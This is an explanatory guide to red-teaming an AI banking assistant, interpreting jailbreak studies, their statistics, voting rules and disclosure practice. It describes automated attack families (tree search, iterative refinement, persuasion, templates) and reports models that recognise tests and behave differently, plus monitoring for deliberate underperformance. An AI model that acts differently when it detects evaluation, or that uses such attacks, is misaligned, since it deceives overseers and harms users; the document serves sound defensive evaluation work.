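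Whether anyone has ever broken a model is no longer informative once enough people have tried. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They broke all 13 leading models they attacked, but succeeded far more often against some than others. At 400 attempts a week, the bank would need 12 years to make 250,000.

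In the contest, attacks that had broken the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that a team with only a few hours should begin with attacks that have worked on the most robust models.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

When UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If every system breaks eventually, a more useful measure is how long it takes. The report gives the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long but still less than a working day.

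Each of these times comes from a single test, so luck could have played a large part. Suppose testers have the same chance of success in every hour, and need *T* hours on average. The chance that they find nothing in *t* hours is then

*e*^(−*t*/*T*)

Under this assumption, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average time of anywhere from about 2 hours to nearly 280. The evidence that the two systems differ is stronger. If they had been equally hard to break, there would have been only about a 2% chance of the second taking at least 40 times as long as the first. The second system was probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be very different from 40.

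The same formula gives a lower limit on *T* after a test with no successes. Setting the chance of finding nothing to 5% gives *T* ≈ *t*/3. If the bank's testers attack for 60 hours in total and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence that testers like them would need at least 20 hours on average. In practice, the chance of success changes from hour to hour. It may be high at first, while testers try public jailbreaks, and rise again later if they learn how the filters behave. The limit applies only to people of similar skill, and UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

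The seven-hour figure also applies only to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily, even on the same model, so the bank can't assume that its supplier has defended against fraud as carefully as against biological weapons.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's safety tests, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

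This happened despite a great deal of other testing. Four private red teams had access from June 3, more than a month before the July 9 launch, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI also ran automated searches for the equivalent of 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a widely used AI chip. The best universal jailbreak from these searches initially let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, an attacker using that jailbreak could complete none of them.

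In the same month, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that had withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, while UK AISI's experts adapted theirs using inside information, and OpenAI was fixing jailbreaks as the experts reported them. Someone who read only FAR.AI's result could easily overestimate how long the model would withstand an expert's attacks.

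### Limited access and closed accounts

UK AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' decisions in real time. Real attackers and the bank's testers see none of this, so they would probably need more time than UK AISI did. A week of failed attempts through a chat window is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a week of failed attempts by testers who have this information.

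Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded against one defence, MELON, 76% of the time without any information about it and 95% of the time with a full description. They recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system. A determined attacker may eventually work out the same details, but testers don't have enough time to do so in a short test.

Message limits on each account also slow testers down. Suppose the bank's assistant accepts 20 messages an hour from each account. Sending 25 messages for each of 40 goals would take one account 50 hours, longer than the working week. The same limit might barely slow a criminal who has several accounts and months to work.

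An account used for repeated attacks may not stay open for long. If someone repeatedly tries to get forbidden help from GPT-5.6, OpenAI can put the account under stricter blocking, restrict what it can do, or ban it. Companies that build products on the model can label each request with an identifier for the end user, so OpenAI can act against that user alone. If the bank's supplier has a similar system and the bank doesn't use the identifiers, a week of attacks could put the service at risk for every customer. The bank should warn the supplier before testing and ask it not to treat the testers' accounts differently from other accounts.

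### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual if it detects that someone is testing it. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that wrote that it intended to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The monitor could read only what the models wrote, so it would have missed any that recognised the test without mentioning it.

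Agents can learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment. Despite attempts to hide the information, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The problem may be growing. A December 2026 headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed, credited to The Decoder, said that OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

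Whether a model recognises a test may not matter much for an ordinary jailbreak, because a hostile message looks hostile whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. It matters more for agents. If the bank's dummy account belongs to "Test User" and holds exactly $10,000, the assistant might refuse a transfer that it would have made from a real account. The testers could repeat the attacks on an account with an ordinary name and a few months of payments. If the assistant fails more often there, it may have recognised the first account as a test.

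An operator with access to past conversations can also use them to test a new model. OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each one. From these it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's known rates, and the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Real conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but this method estimates how often the model fails in everyday use, not under a new attack.

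### Changes after the test

Published scores can go out of date because suppliers can change a model without renaming it. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares the new models with recent versions of its earlier ones and warns that the earlier models' scores may differ from those published at their launch.

The target can also change during the test. UK AISI and OpenAI alternated between attacks and fixes, so a success rate across all rounds wouldn't describe any version that users had.

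Testers can detect some unannounced changes to a system by saving a few attacks and resending them each day. If the system hasn't changed, a jailbreak that works 80% of the time has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing five times in a row, so five straight failures almost certainly mean the supplier has changed something. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time is much less useful, because it would fail five times in a row about a third of the time even without a change. Testers should also resend some attacks that failed, since an update can weaken a system too.

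A system still needs a retest after a switch to a more capable model, because the new model may be no more resistant to attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no relationship (*R*² = 0.097).

Open-weight models are different because downloaded copies don't change by themselves. FAR.AI points out that DeepSeek can't repair existing copies of V4-Pro, so the public jailbreak will work on them indefinitely. A bank that runs its own copy could still put a filter in front of it, but a criminal would have no reason to.

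### How much testing time is enough?

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers should give evaluators enough time for the risk and method involved, with at least 20 business days suggested for most cases. The bank's test lasts five, but that part of the code covers large-scale risks from the most capable models, not one company's chatbot.

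The number of days is also a crude measure, since it doesn't show how many people tested or how skilled they were. Fifteen minutes was enough to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while more than a month of testing by four firms didn't find all the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues set no time limit. They think evaluators should try as hard as they can to break a defence and trust it only if they fail.

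The bank can base the length of the test on its threat model. Suppose it wants to show that fraudsters as skilled as its testers would need at least 40 hours on average to succeed. By the *t*/3 rule, its testers would have to attack for 120 hours without success. By Ofcom's proportions, the bank's four testers would spend only about 60 combined hours of their week on attacks. The bank could double the number of testers or accept the weaker conclusion that such fraudsters would need at least 20 hours on average.

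### What short tests are good for

Testers don't need a month to identify most weak systems. If a jailbreak already in circulation reliably gets a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's data, testers can find that out in the first 15 minutes of a week-long test, and managers can take the assistant offline that morning. The testers can then spend the rest of the week helping to fix the problem instead of measuring it more precisely.

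This first check has to include both plain requests and at least one real jailbreak, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed when tested only with plain requests. It should also test the product exactly as customers get it. A weakness that shows up only when the filters are off is worth fixing, but may not justify shutting the assistant down.

Short tests can also be repeated often. If an update reopens an old weakness, a daily replay of past jailbreaks will usually reveal it within a day, whereas a thorough annual test would leave it open for six months on average. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also ran new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a large improvement, but the comparison favours Astra if the set contains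 jailbreaks that testers originally found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed set of attacks gets easier to pass over time because developers learn to block those particular messages. OpenAI reduced the success rate of its best automated jailbreak from 10% to zero, but UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round. The bank could guard against this by devoting half of each short test to old attacks and half to ones the supplier hasn't seen.

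## How do results become a written judgement?

By Friday evening the bank's testers have a log, several failure rates, a coverage table and a short list of failures graded by severity. Their managers want a page or two with a recommendation. The testers could write quite different reports from the same numbers, and one published study includes enough data to show how.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) released *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* in June 2026 and has since rescored and extended it. The latest version covers three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

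### From 7,826 goals to three rates

AI4I collected 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories and 55 subcategories, ranging from hate speech to exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It used four families of attack:

- *Tree search* (TAP) writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising ones and revises them, for up to three rounds.
- *Iterative refinement* (PAIR) reads each refusal and rewrites the request, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams.
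- *Persuasion* (PAP) sends a single recast request.
- *Fixed templates* (h4rm3l) use six different disguises.

An open-weight model with its refusals removed served as the attacker. During the attacks, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models then voted on each flagged reply, and AI4I counted a successful attack if at least four judged the reply harmful.

Only tree search and persuasion attacks were used against all three models, so they give the fairest comparison. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, with one tree search attempt and one persuasion attempt for every goal.

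| Confirmed successes | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
| Persuasion | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Both | 902 (5.76%) | 426 (2.72%) | 1,282 (8.19%) |

If the attempts were independent, the 95% intervals for the bottom row would be 5.4% to 6.1%, 2.5% to 3.0% and 7.8% to 8.6%. The attempts aren't quite independent, because both attacks used the same goals and many of the goals are similar. Still, with samples this large, chance is a minor concern compared with the choices made in producing the numbers.

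One such choice is which attacks to average. Fixed templates made up about 70% of all attempts on Opus 4.8 and hardly ever worked. If AI4I had pooled all four attack families, the model's attack success rate would have been about 2% instead of 5.76%.

An average over two attacks also understates what someone who tries both can do. On Fable 5, at least one of the two attacks succeeded on between 393 and 426 goals (5.0% to 5.4%), depending on how many goals both succeeded on. That is about twice the 2.72% average. On Fable 5.1, the range is 8.8% to 16.4%.

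Raw totals are an even worse basis for comparing models. Across all the attacks it ran, AI4I confirmed 1,315 successes against Opus 4.8, 620 against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attack families, so the similar totals for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 don't show that the two models are equally weak.

### How the voting rule changes the result

AI4I kept each judge's vote, so it could recalculate the rates under every possible rule.

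| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Two | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| Three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| Four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Sampling error on the Opus 4.8 rate is less than half a percentage point either way, but the rate can range from 1.37% to 10.39% depending on the voting rule. A report that gave only the confidence interval would look far more precise than it is.

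Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, so its place in the ranking is well supported. The order of the other two depends on how many votes the rule requires. Opus 4.8 is the weakest model if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if the rule requires three or more.

The ratio between the two Fable models grows from 2.2 under the one-vote rule to 5.0 under the unanimous rule. AI4I takes this as a sign that the successes against Fable 5.1 are truly harmful and not judge noise. That may be right, but a unanimous rule gives every judge a veto, so the strictest judge has the most influence. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strictest, confirmed only 20.0% of flagged attempts, while GPT-6 Astra Pro, the most lenient, confirmed 66.5%. Requiring five votes instead of four divided the Opus 4.8 rate by 4.2 but the Fable 5.1 rate by only 2.0. Opus 4.8 may have given milder answers, or one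 judge may tend to be lenient toward the kind of answer it gives. People would have to read the replies to determine which.

The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from June, had an even bigger problem of this kind. It used three judges and required two votes, but one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the results it reviewed, so in practice a success needed only one vote from the other two. Tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 901 goals (11.51%) under that panel, compared with 667 (8.52%) under the later panel. But confirmed successes for iterative refinement against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177 under the later panel.

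Someone who quotes 11.5% and someone who quotes 8.5% may therefore both be citing AI4I correctly. A quoted rate should appear with the report version and the voting rule.

### Attempts that drew no answer

The three models also differed in how often they replied at all.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, successes among answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
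| Persuasion, successes among answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will score well. When we count only answered attempts, Fable 5's clear lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappears, and Fable 5.1 remains somewhat weaker than Fable 5, by a factor of about 1.2. Under persuasion, excluding empty replies hardly changes the results, and Fable 5.1's rate of harmful replies is still about 14 times Fable 5's.

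The right figure for the verdict depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how often attacks succeed should use the success rate across all attempts, because an attack fails if the fraudster gets no answer. The rate among answered attempts helps to explain the result and to guess what might happen later. If Anthropic made Fable 5 less inclined to stay silent, its overall rate under tree search might well rise.

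The second figure isn't a like-for-like comparison, however, because each model's rate covers only the attempts it answered, and Fable 5 may have answered a milder selection than Opus 4.8 did. AI4I treats the blanks as refusals to engage, but the model, a filter or the connection could have produced them. The bank's log should record these causes separately, because a developer could remove a filter and a failed connection isn't evidence of safety or danger.

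### What the average hides

The ranking is less clear-cut when the same 15,652 attempts are grouped by type of harm. The rates for criminal and economic harm below come from adding up AI4I's counts.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.52% |
| All ten categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

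For an operator who cared only about cybersecurity and child safety, Opus 4.8 would come last by a wide margin, with a pooled rate of 10.0%. Fable 5.1 would be close to the best, at 3.1% compared with 2.8% for Fable 5. But the bank cares most about fraud, which falls under criminal and economic harm. If its supplier moved it from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the rate in that category would be about eight times as high.

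Results differ even more by subcategory. Attempts at psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, and attempts at white-collar crime 31.7%. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on exploit development (21.9%). The two Fable models together had only three confirmed failures in those subcategories, all by Fable 5 on phishing and ransomware. Fable 5 was the best overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

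The 45.6% is the highest of 165 figures (55 subcategories for three models), and the highest of many noisy figures usually overstates the true rate a little. The subcategories contain between 28 and 599 goals each. Even if the 45.6% came from the smallest, with 56 attempts, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 58%, so the weakness is real. Its exact size is less certain, so a report should give the number of attempts next to the percentage.

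Two models can have nearly the same attack success rate even when different attacks work on them. AI4I notes that child safety is the only category where Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5. But their rates of 5.02% and 5.15% represent 75 and 77 successes in about 1,494 attempts each, which is a tie. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, successes from tree search fell from 76 to 41, while successes from persuasion rose from 1 to 34.

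The overall average also depends on how many goals AI4I put in each category. About a fifth of the goals concern decisions and thinking, a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. Some answers in that category may not break any rule. Only about 4% of the goals concern intellectual property. Real attackers will have other priorities, so 8.19% isn't a forecast of how often they would succeed.

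### Limits that affect the verdict

The most serious limit is that the headline comparison used two different attacking models. AI4I attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B, and Fable 5.1 with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. If the newer model is a better attacker, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than it is.

AI4I gives three reasons to think that the difference between the attackers explains little of the gap. A better attacker should help about equally in both families of attack, yet the gap is very large for persuasion and, by AI4I's account, zero for tree search among answered attempts. A better attacker also shouldn't make a target look safer, yet tree search succeeded on far fewer child-safety goals. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same model family.

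The first argument is weaker than it sounds. AI4I's own table does show a gap under tree search, 12.07% against 9.74%. There is also little reason to expect an equal effect under persuasion and tree search. Persuasion gives the attacker a single message, so success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, whereas tree search can discard a bad draft and try again. The second argument is better, although Anthropic may have fixed that weakness. AI4I stands by the direction of the change but not its exact size, which seems fair.

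A small experiment could mostly settle how much of the gap is due to the newer attacker. The attacker would send Fable 5 one persuasive message for each of 500 randomly chosen goals. About two messages should succeed if the attacker made no difference, and about 38 if it accounted for the whole gap.

The judging also has gaps. The panel saw only the replies that the scoring model had flagged, so it could not catch successes that the scoring model missed. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacking model also did its own scoring, so the panel may have received a slightly different selection. No one has checked the verdicts against human readers at scale, but AI4I read a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1's answers to persuasion. About a fifth of those replies opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. An auditor who read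 only the first lines would wrongly mark them as safe.

Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 but only 27 on Fable 5, where a software bug stopped the run. AI4I dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost, and didn't run fixed templates on that model either. AI4I also tested the models through an API, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product, so an operator's version might do better or worse.

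### Two verdicts from the same data

A careful summary of the study might read like this:

> In 2026 AI4I attacked three Anthropic models through an API. For each of 7,826 harmful goals, it ran one automated tree search and sent one persuasive message, making 15,652 attempts per model. At least four of five model judges confirmed a harmful reply in 5.76% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (902), 2.72% on Fable 5 (426) and 8.19% on Fable 5.1 (1,282). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 appears much weaker than Fable 5 against persuasion, but a newer attacking model may account for part of the difference. Every model had at least one subcategory in which more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. The judges saw only flagged replies, so some successes may not have been counted. Nobody has audited the verdicts at scale. The results don't cover human attackers, finished products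 or later versions of the models.

The data don't support this shorter one, although every number in it has a source:

> Fable 5 is safe for public use because it resists 97% of attacks. Fable 5.1 is three times as easy to jailbreak, so operators should return to the older model.

The 97% applies to an equal mix of two attacks, one of which barely works on Fable 5. It also gives a wrong answer about misinformation the same weight as one about ransomware. Calling a model "safe" would require a limit on acceptable harm, and AI4I set none. The "three times" figure could be 2.2 or 5.0 under another voting rule, and it doesn't account for the change of attacker. Fable 5 left 44% of these attempts unanswered, but the test set contained only harmful goals, so it can't show how often going back to that model would also mean turning away honest customers.

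AI4I concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This holds for an attacker who would accept any of several thousand harmful answers. An attacker with one particular goal, using a tree search of up to three rounds, failed more than 90% of the time on average. AI4I also warns that at millions of interactions a day such rates mean a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates apply only to attacks, and most interactions aren't attacks, so the amount of harmful output depends on what share of interactions are attacks, which AI4I didn't measure.

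### What the report should contain

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and found no standard for what to disclose. Three of the six exercises published examples of harmful output, and only one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost. Some testers with little time had kept returning to whichever risk was easiest to trigger, much as the bank's testers did with dishonest letters, and readers of a bare summary could not know this. Feffer and colleagues therefore wanted reports to name the significant risks that a team knowingly left untested.

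They could judge only what companies had made public, and internal reports may have been better. But the public reports didn't improve much over the next year. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025. Only one endpoint across all nine came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None described how closely related the trials were, so readers couldn't work out the effective sample size. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover anything from 2026. AI4I's study does much better. It gives a count beside nearly every percentage, so readers can see that the lead on child safety is two attempts.

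The table below lists what a short report needs, with each entry filled in for the bank. The dates and the details of the second reading are invented.

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Exact model name and version from the supplier; tested 16–20 November 2026 |
| Configuration | Live product with its usual system prompt and filters; ordinary customer accounts |
| Threat model | A fraudster with a chat window, no inside knowledge and about a week to spend |
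| Effort | Four testers without fraud experience; about 60 hours of attacks in total |
| Counts | 9 of 400 attempts, 3 of 40 goals, 2 of 20 campaigns |
| Intervals | 1.2% to 32% per campaign; 1.0% to 4.2% per attempt if attempts were independent |
| Judge error | Staff read all 400 replies; a second reader checked 100 at random and agreed on every one |
| Coverage | 12 of 20 combinations of harm and attack, all in English text |
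| Severity | One serious failure (details of fraud checks); the other eight minor (dishonest letters) |
| Untested | Hidden instructions; anything but fixed templates against other customers' data; other languages |
| Confidence | High that the serious failure is real; low on how often such failures happen |
| Retest | After any change of model, prompt, filter or tool, and by 20 February 2027 in any case |

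The *configuration* entry needs more thought than some others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to state which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, developers must also describe how hard the testers tried, for instance in hours spent. The same rule suits a test for fraud.

*Judge error* should include its own uncertainty. If two readers agree on all 100 replies, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3%, which is more than the bank's measured failure rate of 2.25%. The second reading is still useful, but the report shouldn't call the count exact. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends stating uncertainty openly and putting bounds on it where possible, on the grounds that false precision is worse.

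A report should state its *confidence* in each claim separately. If the bank's testers have reproduced a conversation in which the assistant reveals how the bank's fraud checks work, they can be nearly certain that this can happen. They still know very little about how often a skilled fraudster would succeed, so a single label of "medium confidence" would be too low for the first claim and too high for any claim about frequency.

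The events that call for a retest should be specific enough that someone will notice them. They should include minor version changes. In AI4I's results, confirmed successes from persuasion rose from 33 on Fable 5 to 597 on Fable 5.1, and even if the new attacker accounts for half of that increase, nobody could have predicted the rest from the version number. A new public jailbreak should also trigger at least a quick check. So should a new ability, such as moving money, because it changes what an attacker can gain. If only the judging rule changes, the team can rescore the old replies, as AI4I did, provided it kept them.

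Kaur has a longer template for tests that find no failures, with 22 fields for each category of harm. Besides the counts and intervals, it includes the smallest difference the test could detect, chosen in advance, and how often the same attack breaks a model known to be vulnerable. The bank's five harms would need 110 entries, more than most managers will read, so the template works better as an appendix. It also has no fields for the date, the safeguards or the severity of a failure, which a report on a live product needs.

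### Matching the claim to the evidence

The last check before sending the report is whether its wording claims more than the results support. For tests with no failures, Kaur grades the permitted claims by strength. Each column in the table below is headed by a failure rate that would be too high, and each number is how many independent prompts must pass before the team may make the claim. The acceptable failure rate is half the rate at the top of the column.

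| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rate is below this limit, with 95% confidence" | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| "The odds have shifted twofold towards acceptable" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| "A system this bad would pass less than 5% of the time" | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| "The odds have shifted tenfold" | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| "The odds have shifted a hundredfold" | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

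The first claim is always available because a small test simply gives a high limit.

In AI4I's data, for example, none of the roughly 725 persuasive messages about cybersecurity drew a confirmed harmful reply from Fable 5. If the reader is worried about a 1% failure rate, this result satisfies every row but the last. If the reader is worried about a 0.1% rate, it supports only the first claim, with a limit of about 0.4%. These claims would cover only persuasion. Tree search succeeded four times in the same category, so the general statement "Fable 5 resists attacks on cybersecurity" would be false.

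Related prompts and a judge's misses raise all these numbers. The ladder applies only to clean results, and the bank had nine successes, so it should report the counts and intervals instead.

Some harms are so rare that no feasible test can change the estimated risk much. For those, Kaur recommends that the report state that clean results can't settle the question and name the other evidence behind the decision. This is uncomfortable to write, but the usual wording, "we observed no harmful outputs", lets readers assume far more than the test can support.

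### One grade or a profile?

Managers tend to want a single grade because it is quick to read and easy to compare. The MLCommons benchmark gives each system one of five grades. For four of them, Maple and colleagues divide the system's rate of unsafe replies by that of a fixed reference system. A result of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference system's rate.

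Dividing a system's failure rate by that of a reference system removes the judge's errors that affect all systems alike, but it also makes the grade depend on the reference. A system that fails 14% of the time is "Good" if the reference fails 10% of the time, but "Poor" if the reference fails 2% of the time. The plain-request test is also too small to support a grade of "Excellent". Each system received 264 plain requests, so one unsafe reply would put its failure rate at 0.38%, already above the threshold for that grade. Even with no unsafe replies, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the threshold.

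The main argument for a profile is that systems with the same average can fail in different areas. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) finds markedly different weaknesses across 11 categories in three models with unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, so the overall scores would hardly help an operator choose among them. The paper adds that even top-level categories can hide important failures, as AI4I's subcategories also suggest.

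But each result in a profile rests on less data. The MLCommons benchmark has only 24 plain requests for each kind of harm, and a system that passed all 24 could still fail 12% of the time. Maple and colleagues are withholding each system's results by harm until they can calculate margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. A small team has the same problem, so the bank should print "0 of 10" in its table rather than "0%", which would make the result look stronger than it is.

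One compromise is to keep a profile of separate scores but let certain failures override other results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight dimensions separately, each in a band from 0 to 4. If an AI system takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety band is 0, however well it does on other safety tests. If no suitable test exists for a type of system, the entry is "N/A", so the missing result doesn't count as a failure.

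This arrangement would suit the bank, but with a far lower threshold. One reproducible leak of another customer's data would be enough to decide the verdict, however well the assistant did on dishonest letters or on average. Managers have one decision to make, so the report can open with one recommendation, such as "keep the assistant online, but remove its access to the fraud-check manual". The profile then shows the reasons for it and which weakness to deal with next.

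### Disclosing attacks without spreading them

The supplier's engineers need to see a successful attack in full to reliably fix the weakness it exploited. Most other readers don't need the exact wording, and some could misuse it, so the team has to decide who sees the full attack.

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also asked whether attackers lack information or materials, because explaining an attack matters less if the hard part is obtaining the materials.

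The published results include success rates for broad kinds of attack, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but leave out the attack messages, the code and the list of attacks used. Withholding these details protects the public, and it also protects the benchmark, because developers could otherwise train their models on the test. Authorised auditors can see the full record, but ordinary readers cannot check the quality of the attacks.

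Withholding more results isn't always safer. Maple and colleagues looked equally closely at child sexual exploitation and weapons capable of mass casualties. They don't plan to publish results for individual systems on weapons, but they expect to do so on exploitation once the margins of error are ready, because child-safety experts told them the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

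For its examples, AI4I instead printed some of the plain harmful requests and the opening words of the replies, cutting each reply off before anything useful. It left out the rewritten messages that had got the model to comply, so readers can see that the model agreed to help but can't copy the attack. The bank could do the same for its managers, who may not believe that the assistant fails until they see it happen.

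Teams disagree about whether to tell a developer about a technique that is already well known. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks over several messages, withheld the exact prompts but offered the full material to researchers on request. It gave developers no advance notice, because the framings that had worked, such as a claim of academic purpose, were already in the literature. Restricting access to the prompts seems sensible. Giving no notice is harder to defend, because a developer may know a technique and still not know that it works on the current version of the model.

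Reporting a jailbreak privately takes more effort than it should, which may explain some of the reluctance. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that some of these systems existed. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers usually has to fill in several forms, so Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can go to many recipients. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the tester reached it and the tester's location. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name.

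The bank should work out where to report its findings before testing starts, because the obvious channel may not accept them. Anthropic, for example, invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. But fraud and scams that don't involve malware are outside the scope of its cyber safeguards, so a jailbreak that helps someone open an account under a false name would probably have to be reported elsewhere.

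Some material shouldn't go into a report. In many countries it is a crime to possess or send sexual images of children, whatever the reason, so a tester who attaches one as evidence may break the law. Only one of the 12 reporting systems gives guidance on this. A team that tests for such harms needs legal advice before it begins.

The bank can write two documents about its own findings. The summary for managers would name the kinds of attack that worked, with counts and severity, but leave out the attack messages. A restricted annex would hold the complete exchanges for the supplier and the few staff who have to fix the problem. Those staff will need the original messages after the fix to check that they no longer work and to try variations.
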